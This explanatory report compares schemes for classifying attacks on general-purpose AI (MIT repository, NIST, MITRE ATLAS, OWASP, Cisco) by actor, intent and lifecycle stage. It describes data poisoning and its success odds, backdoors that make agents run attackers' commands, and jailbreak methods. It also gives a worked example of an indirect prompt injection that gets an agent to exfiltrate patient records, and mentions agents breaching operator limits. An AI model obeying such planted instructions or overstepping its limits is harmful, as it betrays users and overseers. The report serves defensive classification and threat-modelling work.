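# Classifying security risks to general-purpose AI by actor, intent and lifecycle stage

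## Attacks on general-purpose AI and the three questions asked about them

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different tasks, rather than a single job such as filtering spam. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write, translate, program and answer questions. Attackers break into the computers that run these systems, as they do with other software. They also exploit the way models learn their behaviour from data and take instructions in ordinary language. Researchers and standards bodies keep lists of such attacks, and many of these lists are sorted by who causes the risk, with what intent, and at what stage of the system's life.

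Definitions of general-purpose AI require breadth but are vague about how much. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, requires "significant generality" and a model that developers can build into many downstream products. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) would count even a model confined to biology, provided it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and draft treatment plans. It also distinguishes the model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a model and other parts, including a content filter. An attacker can target the model or the system around it.

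### From a web page to a harm

Suppose someone posts the same comment under many news articles, claiming that one vaccine maker's products are safer than a rival's. They hope that a future language model will learn the claim and repeat it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies this way of getting claims into training data.

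The risk source here is training on text that strangers can write. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. It exists even if nobody exploits it, and honest mistakes on web pages reach models in the same way. A vulnerability is a narrower concept. It is a particular weakness that an attacker can use, such as a comment form that accepts posts without a login, or a filter that lets the comment through. The attack is the act of deliberately posting the comment.

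Most such attempts would come to nothing. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds by scanning 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers draw, and multiplying the chances of getting past each step:

P(inclusion) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is roughly one success in 750 tries. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000, which is within reach of automated posting. The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that number sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poison in that study made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, so the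 number needed to change what a model says about a vaccine may well be different. Graf and colleagues also swapped their text into archived pages rather than posting it on live sites.

Now suppose the comment does get in, the finished model repeats the claim to a patient, and the patient turns down a treatment and falls ill. The illness is the harm, and the whole event is an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in 2024 by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, separates incidents, which are actual harms, from hazards, which are potential ones. The full definition, which the blog beSpacific reproduces, covers events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the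 environment. In wider use, and below, an incident can also be an event that nearly caused harm. (Readers who move between documents should watch the word "hazard": Gipiškis and colleagues note that some standards use it for what they call a risk source.)

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A database of risks can therefore include the poisoned comment years before there is any related incident to record in a database of incidents.

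### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The AI system is the target in the vaccine example, but attackers can also use AI as a tool. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups use it to assist their cyber operations, which may target networks that contain no AI. The classifications below concern attacks on AI systems.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) made a similar distinction early, using the example of a program that learns to detect break-ins on a computer network. The paper reserved "attack" for an act against the learning program and used "intrusion" for an act against the computers it protects. The two often occur in sequence, since an attacker may corrupt the detector to get past it.

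A language model can be both the target of an attack and a tool for one. A person who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code has attacked the chatbot's safeguards, and if they then run the code on a hospital's computers, they are attacking the hospital with AI. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, can be target and tool within a minute if an attacker hijacks it and has it send out its user's files. Anyone who classifies such an incident only by its final damage will miss the step that the AI's developer could have prevented.

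The border with ordinary computer crime is less clear. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable, but a defender who relied on the NIST taxonomy alone would find little about someone copying the model off a server.

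### The main kinds of attack

In *data poisoning*, the attacker puts harmful examples into the data a model learns from. The vaccine comment is one case. Vassilev and colleagues describe another, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users corrupted it in less than 24 hours.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors because the tests don't contain the trigger. Poisoning training data is one way to plant a backdoor, and the consequences can go well beyond odd text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a model's early training text. The resulting agent would run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, even though all its later training was clean.

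*Adversarial examples* are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a trained model err, without interfering with its training. The change is often so slight that a person would see no difference. Researchers have used such inputs to make image classifiers misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Users have jailbroken models by asking them to play a character without scruples, or by writing the request in a code or a less common language that the safety training did not cover.

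*Prompt injection* exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the instructions of the company running the application. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, an attacker might send an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward the user's correspondence. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and writers disagree about the boundary between them.

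*Extraction* means getting information out of a model by querying it. Attackers can recover training data, for instance by supplying the start of a passage and letting the model complete it with a real person's phone number. They can also recover facts about the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that derived one layer of a commercial language model from its answers alone.

*Theft of weights* is cruder and gives the thief more. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so an outsider who breaks in or an employee who abuses their position can take the whole model by copying the file. The thief can then retrain it to remove its refusals, or study it at leisure to design further attacks.

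### Who, with what intent, at what stage

A question about an attack is worth asking if different answers would lead a defender to act differently. The vaccine comment is a fair test of all three questions.

The actor affects which defences help. An outsider depends on site owners to let strangers post, on crawler operators to copy the comment, and on model developers not to filter it out. Graf and colleagues stress that the attacker has little or no direct control over any of this, so a defence at any of these points could stop the comment. An employee who can write to the training data bypasses all of these defences, including comment moderation. Restricting who can change the data and recording who did would help against such an insider.

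An attacker's job title can mislead about whether the attack is an insider one, though. In January 2026 the technology site Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed AI companies corrupted training data. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source of *The Register*. The campaign asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the bad data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. This method doesn't require a job at an AI company, so for a defender choosing controls, the members count as outsiders.

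The question of intent covers both whether the harm is deliberate and what the attacker wants. A web page that is wrong by mistake does not adapt to a filter, whereas Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools on poisoned text before posting it. They consider attackers who want a model to spread particular claims and attackers who want to degrade it, for example by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. They also tested a defence in which another model rewrites web text before training. Rewriting removed the nonsense-inducing strings, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived with their meaning intact. Rewriting would therefore protect a developer fairly well against sabotage but poorly against propaganda, even when both are posted through the same comment form.

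The stage at which an attack occurs affects both how to remedy it and where to place defences. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on an entirely invented web page that ranked technology journalists by hot-dog eating, with the writer in first place. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The post's title refers to training data, but the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching the web as they answered. If so, the remedy is to drop the page from the search results or to trust such pages less. If a model had learned the claim in its early training, Graf and colleagues warn, the developer might have to retrain it from scratch. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences against poisoning into those that remove suspicious data before training,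 those that limit its effect during training, and those that look for damage in the finished model.

### Where the questions came from

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes at a time when the typical learning system was a spam filter or an intrusion detector. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter training by manipulating the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe a learner without changing it. *Specificity* runs from a targeted attack on one or a few inputs to an indiscriminate attack that aims to cause any error. *Security violation* separates integrity attacks, which make the system let through something it should have caught, from availability attacks, which cause so many mistakes that people stop using the system.

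They also matched the classes with defences, which was the point of having classes. Against causative attacks they proposed regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity when the learner chooses its rule f:

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) ]

The sum measures how badly f fits the training examples, J(f) grows with the complexity of f, and λ sets the balance between them. A larger λ reduces the influence of both the attacker's examples and the legitimate ones on the result. They suggested adding some randomness to the learner's boundary to defend against targeted attacks, and hiding information to defend against exploratory attacks. They called the work on defences speculative, and much of it does not carry over directly to language models.

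The influence axis roughly corresponds to the question of stage, and the specificity and violation axes together partly answer the question of intent. The scheme does not classify actors. It assumes that every adversary is malicious and does not distinguish between an employee, a supplier and a stranger. The violation axis also has no place for stolen secrets, a gap that Vassilev and colleagues fill with a separate category for privacy.

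The other source is concern about dangerous AI in general. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified how a system becomes dangerous by combining each of four causes with each of two stages. The examples below are Yampolskiy's.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access sabotages the software or supplies unsafe training data | A hacker reverses the sign of the system's goal |
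| By mistake | The designers leave a bug or specify the wrong goal | The system mishears a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system that had seemed benign for years turns on people |

Yampolskiy's classification includes the actor but mixes it with intent. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what people meant, "independently" names the AI system as the cause, and "environment" means roughly that nobody caused the problem. Yampolskiy concedes that a dangerous property can enter at both stages and that most of the problems fit more than one cell. The vaccine comment fits fairly easily in the top-left cell. A backdoor is harder to place because the attacker plants it before deployment and the damage comes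 after.

The grid is also very coarse for security work. Every kind of attack described above falls in the top row, so a defender can't use the cause to predict which one to expect. The row also includes AI that people deliberately build to be malevolent, including military robots and criminal software. This was Yampolskiy's main concern, and it mostly involves attacks that use AI rather than attacks on it.

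*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) reduced Yampolskiy's matrix to four cells, based on whether a risk arises on purpose or by mistake and before or after deployment, with explicit reference to cybersecurity. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which describes a database of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from the same matrix but recorded actor, intent and timing as separate variables.

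## Choosing a classification scheme

Anyone classifying a risk to AI can usually use existing categories, and five organisations publish the ones most likely to be useful. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the AI Risk Repository, and NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a database called ATLAS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Cisco, the network equipment company, publishes its own framework.

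These schemes sort different units, so they compete less than their publishers sometimes suggest. The MIT repository sorts risk statements taken from published frameworks. NIST sorts classes of attack, while MITRE sorts the individual steps within an attack. OWASP ranks broad risks by importance. Cisco sorts attackers' goals and the methods they use to reach them. Most of the trouble in choosing comes from picking a scheme whose unit doesn't match the material, so it helps to decide first what the classification is for.

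### Starting from the job

A hospital considering its first AI assistant may want to know everything that could go wrong. The MIT repository suits a survey this broad because it includes accidents and other unintended harms. A taxonomy of attacks would be a poor start. NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.), for instance, excludes inaccuracy and other failures without an adversary, so a survey based on it would miss the risk of an assistant getting a dose wrong.

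Once the hospital has chosen a particular assistant, with access to patients' records and a set of tools, it needs to work out how someone could attack that system. This is threat modelling, and ATLAS is the best fit for it. An analyst can arrange the attack steps in ATLAS into a sequence that follows the assistant's actual connections, then look for a step that would stop the rest if blocked. If the hospital were training its own model, it should also go through the NIST taxonomy, which covers attacks from design to deployment.

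ATLAS also works well for writing up an incident, since an incident is a sequence of steps someone took. MITRE used it this way for attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of each attack and identified the techniques the attackers depended on.

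The method needs an attacker, though, and some incidents don't have one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or any adversary. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it is of little use for these incidents. The MIT repository and the second version of Cisco's framework can both classify them.

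OWASP's ranking is a sensible guide to which tests to try first, but its entries are too broad for a tester to know what to type. Cisco's entries are narrower, and *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, as one of the framework's uses. MITRE has started to supply the tests themselves. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports playbooks for imitating attacks, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

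When the purpose is compliance, an auditor or a customer often chooses the scheme, and the classifier should use that one. Where the choice is open, NIST's taxonomy is probably the safest reference, since a public body maintains it and gives each class of attack an identifier. It is still voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it sets no legal requirement. A hospital that cites the identifier for prompt injection shows that it considered the attack, but it does not show that it obeyed a law. The OWASP list is a reasonable second choice because OWASP (2026) maps its entries to NIST's taxonomy, to ATLAS and to CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, so a reader who prefers one of those can find the corresponding entry.

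### Classes of attack and single steps

NIST reissues its taxonomy in dated editions. The taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage at which the attack takes place, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. It first separates attacks on predictive AI, which does jobs such as recognising objects in images, from attacks on generative AI, which produces text and other content. Most readers concerned with general-purpose AI will need the generative half.

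People classifying risks will use the index at the front of the 2025 edition more than any other part. Its half on generative AI has 13 different classes under five headings: availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse violations and supply chain attacks. A class can appear under several headings. Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under four, because an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its answers, extract secrets or get around its restrictions. Citing NISTAML.018 without the heading therefore leaves out the attacker's goal.

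Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model rather than its data, follows the opposite rule and has three identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. Counting identifiers without first checking for such splits and repeats can therefore give the wrong total. A June 2025 notice on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues also lists an error on page x, where the index begins.

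Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, all at MITRE except Tabassi, wrote the first draft of the taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). NIST replaced it in March 2023 with a draft of a new document, AI 100-2. The final version has 2023 in its number, but NIST published it in January 2024, so citations may give either year. The next edition, AI 100-2e2025, came out in March 2025 with a reorganised generative part and the new index. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev said the index would allow precise references to attacks and help companies build products that check compliance.

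NIST's 2025 edition covered agents in less than a page. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information about securing them. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions research by NIST staff on hijacking agents. On 9 November 2026, the agency published a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102, which NIST (2026) says focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them.

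The draft has a general index and a separate one for attacks on agents. The 2025 edition has only general entries for a hijacked agent, such as "indirect prompt injection" or "compromising connected resources", neither of which shows that the target was an agent. The draft entries are provisional, and Vassilev and colleagues are taking comments until 18 December 2026. A classification that has to last should therefore cite the 2025 edition and add the draft entry where the 2025 one is too vague.

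NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", including in the draft. Only the term has changed, and the taxonomy isn't restricted to machines cleverer than people. The draft's abstract is nearly identical to that of 2025 apart from the abbreviation, and its keywords still begin with "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last modified in September 2026, has a picture whose description still refers to "different areas of AI". The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA uses "SI agent" for what other writers call an AI agent. Anyone searching for NIST's recent work on AI security should try both terms.

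ATLAS is a database that MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, its older and much larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A *technique* is a way of carrying out one step in an attack, and some techniques have narrower *sub-techniques*. A *tactic* is the reason for the step, such as getting into the system or stealing data. ATLAS also holds mitigations and case studies, each of which describes an attack as a series of techniques.

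The ATLAS database has grown quickly, so counts of its contents should include a version number. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. Around August 2026, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

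EC-Council's figure of 170 techniques probably includes sub-techniques. Counted that way, the earlier totals were 112 and 140, so the number probably rose by about half in a year rather than doubling in nine months. Much of the new material concerns agents and language models, and Cunningham and Dotter credit a project involving 16 companies, including Microsoft, several banks and a hospital operator. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so "classified with ATLAS", without a version number, could refer to any of a dozen versions within a year.

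### Ranked risks and attackers' objectives

OWASP's list is the shortest of the schemes and the easiest to explain to a manager. The third edition came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
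6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The entries are different kinds of things. Prompt injection is an attack, and the supply chain is a route by which attacks arrive. Excessive agency is a design fault in which developers give an application more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Misinformation is an outcome, and *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) lists biased data, ambiguous prompts and model hallucinations among its causes. One event can easily fall under three or four entries. This overlap does little harm when deciding which risks to worry about, but it makes the list poorly suited to counting incidents.

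The order also changes between editions. Coker reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, unbounded consumption (letting users or attackers run up unlimited computation) from tenth to sixth, and misinformation from ninth to seventh. "OWASP number six" is therefore a different risk in each of the last two editions. The ranking reflects practitioners' views, and for the 2026 edition OWASP (2026) tested those views against incident records.

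OWASP has a separate list for agents, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose entries have codes beginning with ASI. Lumenova AI (2026) describes four of them: abuse of identity and privileges (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), and poisoning of an agent's memory and context (ASI06). OWASP also has another list of ten, the Agentic AI Core Security Risks, which it ranks by severity as judged by experts, starting with tool misuse and access control violations. The two lists are easy to confuse because "the OWASP top ten for agents" could refer to either.

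Cisco tried to cover everything in a single framework. The December 2025 version has four levels. The first contains 19 objectives, which Chang and colleagues call the "why" of an attack. The second and third contain 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The fourth consists of procedures, the exact instructions and tools an attacker uses, which Cisco doesn't count because there are too many and they change too quickly. A separate part of the framework covers 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a model might produce, so the framework is useful to a team that handles both security and content moderation.

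Each technique belongs to one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often use a technique for several. Direct prompt injection, for example, is listed under Goal Hijacking. Listing each technique once makes cases easier to count than under NIST's scheme, which repeats entries. However, the code can indicate the wrong motive. An attack that uses direct prompt injection to steal data still gets a code that begins with Goal Hijacking.

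Cisco published a second version about nine months after the first. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the blurred boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking made labels less reliable, so the company merged the two under Goal Hijacking. It then gave the vacant number, OB-002, to a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong without outside direction. As a result, a code that meant jailbreaking in 2025 now covers failures that involve no attacker, and technique codes that begin with 2 have changed in the same way. Anyone combining old and new Cisco labels in one dataset should convert them first.

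The 2025 report also compares Cisco's framework with its rivals, and buyers may well see the comparison quoted. It scores each scheme on seven dimensions, including content safety, lifecycle coverage, and agents and tools. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists get one "yes" each. Cisco chose the dimensions and gave the scores, and at least one score looks harsh. ATLAS gets a "no" for agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. The "partial" scores are more informative and suggest, plausibly, that NIST's taxonomy covers the lifecycle better than ATLAS or the OWASP lists do.

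### What the schemes record about actor, intent and stage

None of Cisco's seven dimensions concerns who the attacker is. That turns out to be typical.

| Scheme | Unit | Actor | Intent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Statement of a risk | Yes, in broad categories: human, AI or other | Whether the outcome was meant, but not the goal | Yes, before or after deployment |
| NIST taxonomy | Class of attack | Only indirectly, through capabilities, access and knowledge | Goal, as the property of the system that the attacker violates | Yes, in detail |
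| MITRE ATLAS | Technique, grouped by tactic | No catalogue of attackers, though a case study can name one | Immediate aim of each step | Stage of the attack rather than of the system's life |
| OWASP Top 10s | Ranked risk | No | No | Only by implication, as when poisoning points to training |
| Cisco framework | Technique, grouped by objective | No | Goal, and since version 2 also failures without an attacker | Discussed throughout, but absent from the codes |

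The table supports the common complaint that threat taxonomies neglect the actor. It gives less support to the accompanying claim that they record goal and stage well. OWASP's categories mix attacks with accidents, so they don't record goals well, and only NIST records lifecycle stage well. ATLAS orders its tactics by how far an attack has got, which doesn't identify the system's lifecycle stage. Attackers using "persistence", for example, keep a foothold they already have, and the system could be in training or in use.

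Security specialists generally do pay attention to attackers. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK covers 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns. ATLAS comes from the same organisation and has the same basic design, but MITRE's count of its objects does not include groups. A likely reason is that many attacks on AI are still known mainly from research, where the "attacker" is a laboratory and there is no group to describe. If so, the gap should shrink as real attacks accumulate.

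For now, anyone who needs all three questions answered will have to combine schemes. The simplest way is to label the method with an ATLAS technique or a NIST class, then add separate fields for actor and intent. The MIT repository has such fields, but the actor field needs more specific values than "human".

### A poisoned tool in each scheme

Suppose a criminal writes a free tool that checks whether two drugs are safe together, and publishes it where developers look for tools to connect to their agents. The tool works, but its description, which agents read to learn how to use it, contains an instruction to include the patient's full record with every query. Someone in a hospital's IT department connects the tool to the hospital's agent. When a doctor asks about two drugs, the agent follows the instruction and sends the patient's record to the criminal.

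In ATLAS this is a chain of five steps:

1. The criminal publishes the tool. The technique is in MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, AML.T0104, which PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS data, files under the tactic Resource Development. At this point the criminal is still preparing and has touched nothing at the hospital.
2. The hospital connects the tool and so lets it in through the supply chain. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, AML.T0010.005, covers this route.
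3. The doctor's question causes the agent to call the tool. The sub-technique in MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, AML.T0011.002, is for a victim who sets off a poisoned tool while using an agent.
4. The instruction in the description diverts the agent, which is prompt injection.
5. The record leaves as part of the query. Zenity, a security company that helped MITRE write its techniques for agents, describes how attackers can put sensitive information into a tool's inputs so that the transfer looks like a legitimate action.

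Two related MITRE techniques are easy to pick by mistake. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110) applies when an attacker corrupts a harmless tool that the agent already has. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) applies when an attacker leaves the tool alone and plants malicious content where the tool will fetch it. The distinctions matter because different checks apply. Inspecting new tools before connecting them could catch the criminal's drug checker, but it would miss a tool that somebody altered after the inspection, or a malicious document that a clean tool retrieves.

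NIST's 2025 index classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under privacy compromises. The supply chain heading doesn't cover it, even though the malicious tool came from a public registry, because the only entry there is model poisoning and the attacker didn't alter the model. If the tool had stolen the record with ordinary malicious code instead of a hidden instruction, the attack would have no obvious entry in the index.

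The attack falls under at least three headings on the OWASP list for language models, because it is a prompt injection that came through the supply chain and disclosed sensitive information. If the agent didn't need to see full records to check two drugs, the attack also falls under excessive agency. The OWASP list for agents has a closer match, ASI04, which covers compromised tools and plugins. A hospital that wants a single label should choose the entry for the problem it intends to fix.

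Cisco classifies an agent's behaviour as Goal Hijacking when a tool's response gives the agent a new direction. The drug checker redirects the agent through its description rather than its response, but the same reasoning applies because the new direction still came from outside the agent. In the first version, a classifier might have been unsure whether to choose Communication Compromise, an objective that includes tampering with tool calls.

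The MIT repository would classify the theft as a deliberate human act that most likely happened after deployment. Those three values distinguish it from an accident, but a stolen password would get the same ones.

If a foreign intelligence service published the same tool instead of the criminal, the codes in every scheme would stay the same. If an employee of an honest toolmaker slipped the instruction into a drug checker the hospital had used for years, the ATLAS code would change from AML.T0104 to AML.T0110 because the method is different. An outsider who broke into the toolmaker's computers and made the same change would get the same code as the employee. The toolmaker would handle those two cases very differently, so its incident record needs a field for the actor, which ATLAS does not supply.

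## Coding a risk by entity, intent and timing

Of the five schemes, only the MIT AI Risk Repository has a separate field for each of the three questions. The fields are entity, intent and timing, and each has three possible values, so every risk falls into one of 27 combinations. These are too coarse for planning a defence, but the scheme is quick to learn, and a coder who knows its weaknesses will have less trouble with more detailed schemes.

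### How the MIT team built the scheme

*The AI risk repository* (*Patterns*, 2026) explains how researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere collected the risks in the database. They searched for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks and found 17,288 distinct records. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from each decision which records to show next. They stopped after 7,945 records, once the software had run out of relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and users later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

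The team copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks, so older papers that cite the repository describe less than half of what it now contains.

The team left out documents that cover only one category of risk, which excluded specialist lists of attacks. Neither NIST's attack taxonomy nor ATLAS is among the 74 documents. The repository's security risks therefore come from general surveys, which often describe them in a sentence or two.

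To classify the risks, the team used a method called "best fit" framework synthesis. Researchers choose the published scheme that comes closest to what they need, code a sample with it, study the cases that don't fit, revise the scheme and repeat. The team started from Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. It first split the grid's four causes into a *cause*, inside or outside the AI system, and an *intent*. Three rounds of changes followed:

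1. Three coders found "cause" too broad, since it seemed to take in intent and timing as well, and replaced it with "actor". They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, because they had only ever used it where nobody had acted.
2. Two coders cut each question to three answers. Earlier drafts had separate answers for "both" and for "unclear", and these now went together into "other".
3. Four experts and likely users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurred the difference between an AI system that acts and one that people use as a tool. People kill with guns, but a gun is not an actor. The team changed the word to "entity".

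The second change made coding faster, but it also caused most of the trouble with "other" described below.

### The coding rules

| Question | Answer | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by people causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | The risk comes from people and AI interacting, or the cause is ambiguous or unstated |
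| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk comes about while the AI is still in development |
| | Post-deployment | The risk comes about once training is over and the AI is in use |
| | Other | The risk occurs in both phases, or the source gives no clear time |

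Each risk gets exactly one answer per question. If two answers apply, the coder chooses "other".

Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the MIT team took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. Under this definition, a tester's jailbreak of an unreleased model counts as pre-deployment, even if a customer's use of the same prompt after release would count as post-deployment.

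"Expected" is harder to apply, and it does not mean malicious. PromptRiskDB, which copies entries and their codes from the MIT database, has an entry on Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter the pixels of their pictures to break any model that trains on them. Its code is human, intentional and pre-deployment, the same as a saboteur's would be, although an artist may only want to protect their work.

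"Expected" also doesn't seem to cover everything a person foresees. A developer who releases a model knowing that it will leak a little of its training data expects the leak without wanting it. Under a literal reading of the rule, that leak is intentional. The coders don't seem to have read the rule that way, since they marked only 10% of environmental harms as intentional, and developers surely know that data centres use electricity. A coder who follows the repository should probably treat "intentional" as "someone wanted this to happen".

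The rule that is easiest to forget is that the code records how the source *presents* the risk. The MIT coders tried not to infer anything the source had left out, including intent. As a result, the same attack can have different codes. PromptRiskDB has at least three entries that involve poisoned training data:

- In one of them, attackers make small changes to the data to influence the model. The coder marked the intent as intentional.
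- Another lists poisoning among the results of poor quality control in data collection, next to accidental copyright violations. Here the intent is unintentional.
- The last covers both false or biased content and deliberate tampering, and the intent is "other".

None of these is a mistake. The second source is about a developer's failure to check the data, which was unintentional whatever the poisoner wanted. But this means nobody can use the repository to find out how often poisoning is deliberate. A hospital that codes its own risks, by contrast, can investigate them. It should code what it finds and write the description so that another reader would choose the same code.

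The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86%. Another 136 lacked enough information to code. A further 87 were not risks under the team's definition, such as an item that read "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. The remaining 22 were presumably among the descriptions that the paper calls too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

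### Four risks, step by step

The first of the three poisoning entries above also mentions backdoors, whose triggers can be characters, words or sentences. The coder first identifies who makes the decision that causes the risk. The entry refers to attackers, so the entity is human. The attackers want the model to misbehave, so the risk is coded as intentional. They tamper with the data before or during training, so the timing is pre-deployment.

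The last answer is less obvious than it looks. Another entry on PromptRiskDB describes backdoors that an adversary plants in training and exploits when the model is in use. The risk seems to span both phases, which the rules would code as "other", but it is also coded as pre-deployment. An entry about a model that behaved as expected in training and harmfully once deployed has the same code. The coders evidently went by when the attacker gets in. That makes sense for a defender, who would like to stop the attack at that point, but the written rules don't require it.

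PromptRiskDB's entry on jailbreaks describes an actor who removes a model's safety filters and can then generate anything. It is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. A second entry mentions that attackers with access to the model's internals can generate jailbreaks automatically, but its entity is still coded as human. This agrees with the expert's point about guns, since the program is a tool of the person who runs it. The second entry also places jailbreaks "during deployment", so the coder doesn't have to guess the timing.

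A toolchain is the set of programs and code libraries that developers use to build a model. The entry on toolchain flaws is one sentence, which states that the toolchain for large language models is complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". PromptRiskDB's *Software Supply Chains* lists its code as AI, unintentional and pre-deployment. However, the supplement to *The AI risk repository* quotes the same sentence as an example of when to choose "other" for the entity, because either humans or AI could exploit the toolchain.

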